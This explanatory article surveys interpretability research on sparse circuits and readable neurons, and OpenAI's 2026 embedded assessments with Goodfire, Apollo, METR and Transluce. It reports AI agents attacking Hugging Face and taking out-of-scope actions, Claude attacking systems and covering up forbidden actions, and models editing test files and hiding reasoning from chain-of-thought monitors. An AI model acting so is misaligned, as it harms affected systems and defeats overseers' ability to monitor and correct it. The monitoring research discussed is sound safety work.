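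Some nodes also carry information in how strongly they activate. The bracket counter has different values outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list, so a full explanation has to cover how strongly it activates as well as when. In more complex tasks, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

### Bridges to an existing model

Understanding how a sparse model handles Python quotation marks is of little help in understanding GPT-4, so the researchers tried training a sparse model alongside a finished dense one, linked by translators called bridges. A bridge comes before every attention layer and every MLP. Its encoder converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and its decoder converts them back. Each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's residual stream.

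The training combines four goals:

total loss = next-token loss + translation error + dense-to-sparse error + sparse-to-dense error

The translation error compares each model's activations with the bridge's version of them. For the other two errors, the researchers run a text through the first parts of one model, convert the activations with a bridge, and run the result through the remaining parts of the other model. They then measure how far the predictions are from the dense model's. Each of the eight parts of a four-layer model could come from either model, which gives 256 combinations. The researchers trained only on runs that switch models once, which take much less compute.

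They tested the bridges by editing a single channel in the sparse model and carrying the edit across to a four-layer dense model:

change in dense activations = strength × (desired value − current value) × bridge direction

One channel recorded the type of quotation mark. The researchers gave both models a string with a double mark and moved this channel towards its value for a single one. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In another test, they edited a channel that was strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which end in a colon. After the edit, the dense model was more likely to put a colon after "return True", though the effect was weaker.

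These two edits show that a channel in the sparse model can correspond to a usable direction in the dense one, but not that the dense model computes its answer with the same circuit. The researchers chose both channels by hand and call the results preliminary.

### The cost, and the hope of reaching GPT-3's level

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of this difference comes from the hardware. AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. The H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 989 trillion operations per second this way, but only about 60 trillion on its more flexible circuits. When a matrix has only a few nonzero weights scattered through it, the chip must either multiply many zeros or use the slower circuits. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but they say that weight-sparse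 models can never match the efficiency of dense ones, even on chips designed for sparse models.

The researchers therefore rule out training a frontier model in this way, or interpreting one completely with bridges. They hope instead to build a series of readable models, up to one as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. If large and small models reuse the same basic circuits, this series could help researchers know what to look for in a frontier model. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, thousands of times the number of nonzero weights in the largest readable sparse models, although a sparse model may need fewer to do the same work.

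The researchers also propose training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow subject that matters for safety, such as deception or refusing requests. This would take less compute, and it fits the way companies test models for particular dangers. But deception is a much vaguer task than closing a string, and nobody has a set of examples in which the right next token settles whether a model is being deceptive.

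Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, raised a similar problem under Gao's post announcing the paper. Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. OpenAI called the project "a very ambitious bet", and Gao and colleagues accept in the paper that even a successful version would produce enormous circuits for complex behaviour, which people would need automated tools to read. They also accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

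There is little evidence that the size limit has changed since. The abstract for the 2026 conference version still calls scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights a challenge, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review of the field, lists the same limit and the high cost of training.

### Circuits that the original model doesn't use

OpenAI released the sparse models' weights, the pruned circuits and software for viewing them, so outsiders could test this work much more directly than the GPT-4 autoencoder. The most serious criticism was Jacob Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, from February 2026. Drori trained two-layer models on short English stories and repeated the pruning. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, even when counting nodes instead of edges. On the third, one of the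 sparse models had no advantage.

But pruning could also find a circuit for a nonsensical task. Drori changed a task about pronouns so that the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit with about 30 nodes got more than 95% of these right. The circuit for the sensible version had about 10 nodes. There is no reason to expect the full model to contain a mechanism for the changed task, so pruning apparently assembled one from parts that serve other purposes.

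Other circuits work differently from the model they came from. In one, the original attention head attends to the name, while the pruned head attends equally to every token and relies on values that are large only for names. Some nodes also change meaning after pruning. One separates questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original.

Drori's clearest example uses sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", where the pronoun matches the first name. In the examples Drori used for pruning, the two people always have different genders, so a circuit can also get the pronoun right by choosing the gender opposite to the second person's. The full model gets 81% of sentences right when both people have the same gender, so it must mostly use the first name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those produced circuits that used the wrong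 rule.

One cause may be the model's normalization step, which rescales the activations to a standard size. Pruning most of the nodes shrinks the activations, so this step amplifies whatever is left, and a few nodes can then have an effect that originally took many. When Drori held the scaling at its original level, the circuits became much larger. OpenAI's models have a similar step, which may also have made their circuits look smaller than they should.

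Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, which gave smaller circuits than setting them to their average values, as OpenAI did, but later thought that OpenAI's method might have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues had admitted that their circuits would not pass a stricter test, in which the discarded nodes can take any value they have on real text. Drori's results cast more doubt on the 16-fold figure, which relies on automatic pruning for every task, than on the circuits for quotation marks and brackets, which Gao and colleagues checked by hand. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea.

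As a remedy, a commenter on Drori's post suggested that after the researcher picks the nodes to keep, an adversary should choose which of the others to switch off, aiming to make the circuit fail. A circuit that depends on a lucky combination of switched-off nodes would then do badly.

### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a person could say when a single weight matters. They did not prune the model, and they considered all the text it handles instead of one task.

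They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write up to 100 short rules for those tokens as Python functions. In one of OpenAI's sparse models, for example, the rule for one weight is that the current token is "import" or "from". They then tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies, and again only where it doesn't:

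recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored where the rule applies − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

inverse = the same calculation with the weight restored where the rule does not apply

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

Suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is then 0.8, which passes the 0.75 threshold. A rule may apply to no more than half of all tokens, so it can't pass by being too broad.

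The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed. The last column shows results for the strictest test, in which a rule had to do well reliably over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
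| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract's range of 12–31% is higher than the figures in the last column. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share a design and training text. The sparse one did about six times better. Of the weights with a large effect on the loss, about a quarter passed in the sparse models.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that most of a sparse model's weights have an explanation, but they include the weights that are zero, which need none. Of the weights that have an effect in OpenAI's model, 85% had no reliable rule. Some of these may follow a rule that the method can't express, because its rules depend only on nearby tokens and can't refer to meaning. Most of the successful rules are very simple, often a check for one particular token. They also describe when a weight matters but not what it does, a weakness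 that OpenAI's neuron explanations had in 2023 too.

The method can still reveal structure that a neuron's label doesn't show. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Separate weights handle one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

### Cheaper ways to get sparse circuits

Other groups have looked for more efficient ways to get similar benefits. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the activations instead of the weights. Each layer of their five-layer model of children's stories has 8,192 neurons but uses only eight per token. GPT-4o mini was 87% accurate at predicting from a description of a neuron whether it would be active, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The researchers also looked for circuits behind 15 individual predictions. In 14 cases, 50 neurons or fewer were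 enough to keep at least 95% of the model's confidence in its answer, with a median of 12.

Because this model's units are known, Korznikov and colleagues could check whether a sparse autoencoder finds them. They trained one on one layer's output, with the right number of latents and sparsity. The latent closest to each true neuron had an average cosine similarity of only 0.47 with the direction the neuron writes. A transcoder reached 0.71. This supports OpenAI's reason for looking beyond autoencoders, although the model is tiny and real models may store features differently.

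Researchers may be able to trace circuits through the neurons of ordinary models, without special training. Arora and colleagues, who had found that a model can be described as sparsely with its neurons as with autoencoder latents, used the neurons of existing models to trace circuits automatically. If that works widely, the main advantage of OpenAI's sparse models would be their simpler connections rather than their readable neurons.

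Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, pursued an aim that OpenAI had set for itself, to get sparse circuits out of a finished dense model. They approximate each weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

*W* ≈ *AB*

Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a unit that reads from a few dimensions and writes to a few others. Researchers can keep or remove these units one at a time. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, then adjusted the remaining nonzero numbers to recover lost performance. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a sparse model with the same number of nonzero weights that they trained from scratch using OpenAI's method. Their method used 20.6 million tokens, while the sparse training used 2.9 billion, about 140 times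 as many. On two of four tasks, the circuits from the two models were about equally small. On the other two, removing the decomposed model's circuits harmed its performance, but removing the sparse-trained model's circuits did little or no harm.

The 20.6 million tokens don't include GPT-2 Small's original training, so the saving depends on already having that model. Both models were also much less sparse than OpenAI's best examples, keeping nearly a third of the weights instead of one in 1,000. Yan and colleagues also switched off OpenAI's limit on activations when they trained theirs. They applied the method to one matrix in a larger open model, Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights, and needed fewer connections than a transcoder did to reproduce the same behaviour.

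## Interpretability at OpenAI in 2026 and the arrangement with Goodfire

OpenAI's sparse models were a long-term bet on understanding a small network completely. In 2026 the company had more urgent problems. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and researchers were finding it harder to judge a model's intentions from its written reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, who had replaced Sutskever as chief scientist, discussed both in his September essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), which also explains how much he expected from studying a model's internals.

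### Pachocki on reading a model's mind

Pachocki compares interpretability to neuroscience. Researchers can learn about "little mechanisms" inside a network, but its overall behaviour "evades a description we can fully understand". Experimental results also get harder to interpret as models become more capable. OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how a model will generalize from its training to new situations, and Pachocki doubts that anyone will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. In the meantime, he considers ways of checking a model's alignment arguably more important than techniques for aligning it.

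For those checks OpenAI has relied mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The company rewards the outcome but tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself. If a model writes that it will pass a programming test by editing the test file instead of fixing the program, a monitor can catch this. But if OpenAI penalised the model for writing that sentence, the model could learn to cheat without writing it down. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to avoid later pressure to tidy it up.

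Monitoring models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic found something similar in Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

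Pachocki sees "great value" in adding activation monitoring, in which a trained monitor has direct access to the network's internals, and says OpenAI is actively pursuing it. A second monitor could catch misbehaviour that the first misses. If a monitor that reads the reasoning misses 20% of misbehaviour and one that reads activations misses 30%, only 6% gets past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but up to 20% does when they fail on the same cases.

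Such a monitor could work without making the network understandable to anyone, for example as a classifier that outputs a warning and no explanation. Pachocki's example is confessions, in which a model reports on its own misconduct, so a person still reads text written by the model. OpenAI had named monitoring as a use for autoencoder features in 2024. Two years later its chief scientist was still interested in monitoring internals, but the essay mentions neither sparse autoencoders nor sparse circuits.

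Some of OpenAI's other safety work in this period was less related to interpretability. OpenAI's alignment research blog describes LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find data worth including in safety evaluations. According to its full name, it samples over embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text. LASER is meant to make evaluating models more efficient, not to explain how they produce their answers.

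Anthropic's interpretability team also turned towards practical safety work. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable parts, but that its priorities "shifted substantially" over the past year. It now prefers research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind had made a similar turn in 2025. Since full reverse-engineering lost priority at both laboratories, the 2024 departures can't be the whole reason for OpenAI's change of emphasis.

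Anthropic's team has also spent much of its recent effort investigating incidents in which Claude attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey argues that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a natural question for interpretability. Pachocki's short account of the Hugging Face incident covers only behaviour. He reports that OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of their training. This shows how the training generalized in this case, but he doesn't explain what inside the model made the difference.

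### A $5 billion offer that went nowhere

OpenAI sought outside help with this kind of question. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI staff spent the summer trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Meanwhile, Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, an Anthropic-backed startup that tries to work out why models behave as they do.

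Goodfire reportedly turned down the deal with OpenAI because it thought it could be more valuable another way, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That could mean more valuable to its investors, to AI safety or to both. As an OpenAI subsidiary, Goodfire would presumably have found it harder to work with other laboratories.

Altman had a particular interest in Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata had come up with the idea for OpenAI's 2023 neuron project and had since left OpenAI. The talks covered a partnership as well as a purchase.

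The price OpenAI was considering is decent evidence that its leaders thought interpretability had become valuable. It is much weaker evidence about the state of the research inside OpenAI, since a company may want to buy a specialist because it has let its own group shrink, or because it has a good group but faces an emergency.

### Goodfire's work inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations whose staff would work within the company: Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, the laboratory that had extended OpenAI's neuron explanations in 2024.

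Goodfire will send interpretability researchers, who will use its software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, the main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish findings as the work proceeds.

OpenAI gives the four organisations some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with staff and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Checkpoints would let Goodfire run a search like the 2025 one for persona latents during training. A researcher could run the same prompts through each checkpoint, record how active a worrying feature is, and investigate if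 its activity rises. In the 2025 experiments, the toxic persona latent was already more active in models trained on 5% bad data, even though those models showed no misalignment. OpenAI didn't promise this test in its announcement, but it is an obvious use of the access.

The other three organisations have jobs closer to auditing:

| Organisation | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Model internals, for monitoring and debugging training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |
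| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Findings for the company and the public |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an outside check on OpenAI, with a team of six working at the company for four months and allowed to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI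 refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project, with findings on how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to game a reward.

Critics thought even these arrangements fell short. In September, after Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same access as its employees, Altman pledged to do the same. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that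 assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

Those complaints matter less for Goodfire than for the others. A researcher studying activations needs the model, its checkpoints and enough computing power more than office conversations, though it helps to know why somebody changed the training data. The greater limit on Goodfire as an independent check is that if its researchers find a dangerous feature during training, their main task is to help OpenAI fix it rather than tell the public about it.

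Mowshowitz wrote that the arrangement "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", but was still glad that OpenAI was getting extra help. Goodfire adds capacity, and its researchers will work on training runs for OpenAI's own models while there is still time to change them. OpenAI's earlier interpretability projects hadn't done this. The 2024 autoencoder described GPT-4 more than a year after its release, and the sparse models of 2025 were small ones built for study.

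The main argument for calling the arrangement reliance on a contractor is the order of events. OpenAI sought out Goodfire while its own staff were struggling to explain the breaches, tried to buy the company, and settled for a collaboration. If OpenAI's own researchers can't repeat the work, OpenAI could lose the ability when Goodfire leaves, or become dependent on software it does not control. The arrangement is also commercially complicated because a rival has a stake in Goodfire, which now sees some of OpenAI's internal material. OpenAI's rules for the assessments cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

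### Cammarata's case for readable neurons

Goodfire brings OpenAI a research programme that casts doubt on the reasoning behind the 2024 autoencoder. In an October essay, Cammarata argues that networks are "already clean", so researchers can study neurons directly instead of training a second network to untangle them. The essay was widely read. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that one researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year.

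Part of the argument concerns InceptionV1, the image model on which Cammarata and Olah based much of the original case for tangled neurons. Cammarata now attributes the model's unreadable last layer to its design. Cammarata retrained the model with changes from newer designs, which engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, and kept its size and training data the same. The share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%.

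Cammarata also trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the main cause of confusing neurons, the smallest versions should have been the most confusing, since they have the fewest neurons to share among features. Instead, their neurons were less specific. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, where a larger one has separate neurons for different kinds. This is good evidence that superposition isn't the main cause in InceptionV1, but that model only classifies images, and a language model has far more to represent.

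According to the news report on the essay, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars, though its discoverers had ruled out a shared feature in 2020.

For language models, Cammarata proposes that neurons acquire extra meanings by "recursive generalization". One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron would think these meanings were unrelated, but its history connects them. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1's original design and followed its least readable neurons, they also seemed to grow into neighbouring concepts.

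This is more encouraging than if neurons combined concepts arbitrarily, because related meanings are easier to discover and describe. But someone monitoring the "iy" neuron still has to find out which of its meanings is active on a particular token.

Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neurons have one main job treats each neuron's positive and negative activations, its two "poles", separately. In the same preliminary audits, about 7% of poles had two related jobs and 2–4% were not yet understood. Separating the poles makes sense because of the way neurons in many newer models work. Each computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, called the gate and the up value, and combines them:

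activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU(*t*) = *t* / (1 + *e*^(−*t*))

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The gate therefore decides whether the neuron responds, and the up value can make the response positive or negative. With invented numbers:

| Gate | Up | SiLU(gate) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 |
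| −4 | 2 | −0.07 | −0.1 |

In the first row the neuron adds its output pattern to the stream, and in the second it subtracts the same pattern, so the two poles can have different functions. The neuron that promotes "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel writer does so with its negative pole. But counting poles separately makes the overall result look cleaner than counting whole neurons would. If 90% of poles had one main function and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main function at each pole.

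### Tests of the idea

In November, Cammarata's colleagues tested the argument more formally. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer's neurons are divided into groups called experts and a router sends each token to only a few of them. For each token, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They call the effect modest, but even a small rise in loss can mean that a model performs as if it had received much less training, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder.

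They then traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and grouped the cases where it plays a similar role. Most neurons had only one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. This method describes what a neuron does, whereas the 2023 explanations described which texts activate it.

AI agents wrote the descriptions by running experiments on each neuron. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways:

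- Given a description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text.
- When predicted activations replaced the real ones in the strongly active range, they recovered 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be recovered.
- The agents used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a body of 10 billion tokens.

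The 73% result resembles the ablation score from 2023, and it is more informative than the 95%. Random text is an easy comparison, because the subject alone distinguishes a passage that activates a Colorado neuron from a random one. Passages that nearly fit the description are harder, and Huang and colleagues found that OpenAI's explanations failed on passages like these. The new descriptions also work best at extreme activations. According to Tigges and colleagues, neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so a short description can capture much of that influence without covering every response.

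Shone and Dunlap, two Anthropic researchers, one of them in the company's fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion by different methods. They found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once, and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts are more spread out, and it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get one wrong. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow how the model recalls it.

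A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether readable neurons are useful for safety. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches or searches for similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

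The detection result matches the autoencoder tests, in which trained classifiers did better when researchers already had examples of what they were looking for. Neurons are already part of the model, so using them requires no extra training. OpenAI had to train an autoencoder on 40 billion tokens to get latents for one layer of GPT-4, and it would have needed another run for each new model or layer.

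Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron before and after fine-tuning, including in models with emergent misalignment. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. This agrees with OpenAI's 2025 account, in which training on bad advice strengthens a character the model had learned earlier.

### How much of a frontier model this explains

Some prominent researchers were unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. According to the news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of alignment, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

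Potts made that criticism before the November papers, which provide better evidence than the essay did. Hilton's objection is harder to answer with tests of single neurons, because a label for each neuron doesn't explain how thousands of them combine to produce a plan or a lie.

The number of neurons involved adds to this difficulty. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons in total on each token, but a smaller share of the neurons they had. Across the Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The Goodfire test also left alone a "shared expert" that processes every token. With the shared expert's neurons included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12%.

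The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert mostly tokens from Python code, a neuron in that expert can seem to specialise in code because it receives little else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This explanation may not apply to the model Goodfire tested, whose routing depends much less on which token it is processing. Nobody has yet run the check on that model, and inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90% figure.

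All these results come from models that anyone can download. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders don't know whether the techniques work on laboratories' private designs, though it is reasonable to expect that some do. Goodfire's researchers can now try them on OpenAI's models, and Goodfire's promise to publish findings gives outsiders some chance of learning whether they work there.

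## Whether the later work matched the scale of the 2024 work

Goodfire's researchers have only just started at OpenAI, so any comparison of scale must rely mainly on work OpenAI's own staff published from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI has published no autoencoder since June 2024 with a dictionary size (number of latents) close to that of its GPT-4 autoencoder. The comparison is less clear on other measures.

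| Project | Model studied | Size | Tokens or other work | Authors | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron explanations, May 2023 | GPT-2 XL | 307,200 neurons, no dictionary | GPT-4 simulated about 200 million tokens | 10 | Explanations, code |
| Transformer Debugger, March 2024 | Small GPT-2 models | Small autoencoders | No figure | 11 | Software, autoencoders |
| GPT-4 autoencoder, June 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million latents | 40 billion training tokens | 9 | Code, GPT-2 small autoencoders, viewer |
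| Persona latents, June 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.1 million latents | 1,000 latents tested by steering | Wang, Dupré la Tour, Mossing and others | Paper, but not the autoencoder |
| Sparse circuits, November 2025 | New, small Python models | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | 35 billion tokens of training data | 6 | Models, circuits, viewing software |
| Attribution, December 2025 | Two misaligned models | About 2 million latents | 183 pairs of answers | 2, with the Interpretability team | Method and results |
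| Goodfire agreement, November 2026 | OpenAI models in training | No figure | No figure | Goodfire staff | Some findings promised |

The sparse models took a lot of compute to train for what they could do but, by a rough estimate, far less than the GPT-4 autoencoder. Training a network takes about 6 operations per weight per token. An eight-layer sparse model with a 2,048-dimensional residual stream and standard proportions has about 400 million weights, counting the zeros, so one pass through 35 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations. Most of the autoencoder's training compute went to its encoder's forward pass, which takes 2 operations per weight per token. If GPT-4's residual stream is as wide as GPT-3's, that encoder had about 200 billion weights, and its forward pass over 40 billion tokens took about 1.6 × 10²² operations, or 200 times as many. OpenAI trained many sparse models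 and ran hundreds of pruning searches, so the gap between the whole projects was probably narrower than the gap between single runs.

### Why a smaller dictionary can take as much work

Dupre la Tour and Mossing wrote in December 2025 that they "typically use a 2M-latent SAE", which is an eighth of the size of the 16-million-latent autoencoder from 2024. By the 2024 scaling laws, fully training the smaller autoencoder takes about a thirtieth of the compute (8 to the power 1.65 is about 31). If both are trained on the same number of tokens, it takes about an eighth.

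The loss in quality is much smaller than the reduction in size. With 32 active latents per token, the 2024 formula for GPT-4 predicts a reconstruction error of 0.30 for 16 million latents and 0.34 for 2 million. GPT-4o may follow a different curve, but a team with a fixed budget could still reasonably prefer several autoencoders, for different models or layers, to one very large one.

The purpose had also changed. In 2024 the researchers wanted to show that their training method worked at a very large scale, so the size was part of the result. In 2025 they wanted to find the few latents that cause bad behaviour, and much of the work was testing candidates. They steered GPT-4o with 1,000 latents, then tried 15 strengths on each of the best 40. At one answer for each of the 44 test prompts, another model had to grade 44,000 answers in the first round and 26,400 in the second. They still tested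 fewer than one latent in 2,000. With 16 million latents, the same effort would have covered one in 16,000.

A larger dictionary might even have hidden the toxic persona latent. Most autoencoders split concepts into narrower ones as they grow. If the single latent for nasty characters had split into eight, for film villains, war criminals and so on, the effect of each might have been too weak to stand out.

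The attribution method weakens this argument because one gradient calculation gives an estimate for every latent. OpenAI's researchers still used about 2 million latents and haven't explained why. The choice could reflect any of these advantages or a smaller budget.

### Where the authors went

The 2023 paper had ten authors and the 2024 paper had nine. Six people worked on both, which makes thirteen in all.

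| Researcher | 2023 | 2024 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Gao | Yes | Yes | Led OpenAI's sparse-circuits paper, November 2025 |
| Tom Dupré la Tour | No | Yes | Co-wrote OpenAI's persona and attribution studies, 2025 |
| Dan Mossing | Yes | No | Worked on all three 2025 projects, then moved to Anthropic |
| Jeff Wu | Yes | Yes | Left OpenAI by late August 2024 |
| Steven Bills | Yes | No | Left by late August 2024 |
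| William Saunders | Yes | No | Resigned in February 2024 |
| Jan Leike | Yes | Yes | Left in May 2024 and joined Anthropic that month |
| Ilya Sutskever | Yes | Yes | Left in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Nick Cammarata | Yes | No | At Goodfire by October 2026 |
| Henk Tillman | Yes | Yes | Not an author of the sparse-circuits or attribution work |
| Gabriel Goh | Yes | Yes | Discussed the sparse-circuits work with its authors |
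| Alec Radford | No | Yes | Left in December 2024 to do independent research |
| Rajan Troll | No | Yes | Discussed the sparse-circuits work with its authors |

At least eight of the thirteen researchers have left OpenAI, including five between February and August 2024 and Radford that December, so the 2024 departures went well beyond Leike and Sutskever. But Gao, who ran most of the 2024 experiments, and Dupré la Tour, who built several of the comparisons, were still publishing interpretability research at OpenAI at the end of 2025.

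It is less clear whether Goh and Troll still worked at OpenAI by then. The sparse-circuits paper thanks both for discussions and feedback, but it also thanks Radford and Wu, who had left, and several Anthropic researchers, including Olah.

Mossing moved from OpenAI to Anthropic between December 2025 and May 2026. Mossing's name appears on OpenAI's attribution post of 1 December 2025 and on an Anthropic paper of 7 May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, also lists Mossing as an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. The Anthropic paper lists a Jeff Wu, who may be the former OpenAI researcher, but the name is common and no public source confirms whether they are the same person.

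Four of the six sparse-circuits authors (Achyuta Rajaram, Jacob Coxon, Soham Govande and Bowen Baker) had written neither of the earlier papers. So OpenAI was adding people to this research as well as losing them.

Coxon is almost certainly the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that he had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months and still held equity in OpenAI. He therefore moved in about May 2026, six months after the sparse-circuits paper listed a Jacob Coxon at OpenAI. The name, employer, subject and dates all fit, though neither article mentions the paper.

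Coxon resigned over the race to build superintelligence, so his resignation isn't evidence about how either company treats interpretability. His earlier move is more relevant because, if he is the Coxon who co-wrote the paper, two of its six authors went from OpenAI to Anthropic within about six months of publishing it.

### The interpretability team in 2026

OpenAI still had an Interpretability team after the 2024 reorganization. The December 2025 post credits it, and a job advert from 7 March 2026, *Researcher, Interpretability* (2026), describes the team's interests as using internal representations to understand behaviour and building models whose representations are easier to understand. The persona studies match the first interest and the sparse models match the second. The person hired would develop a research plan in mechanistic interpretability, so OpenAI was still willing to start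 new basic research in the subject.

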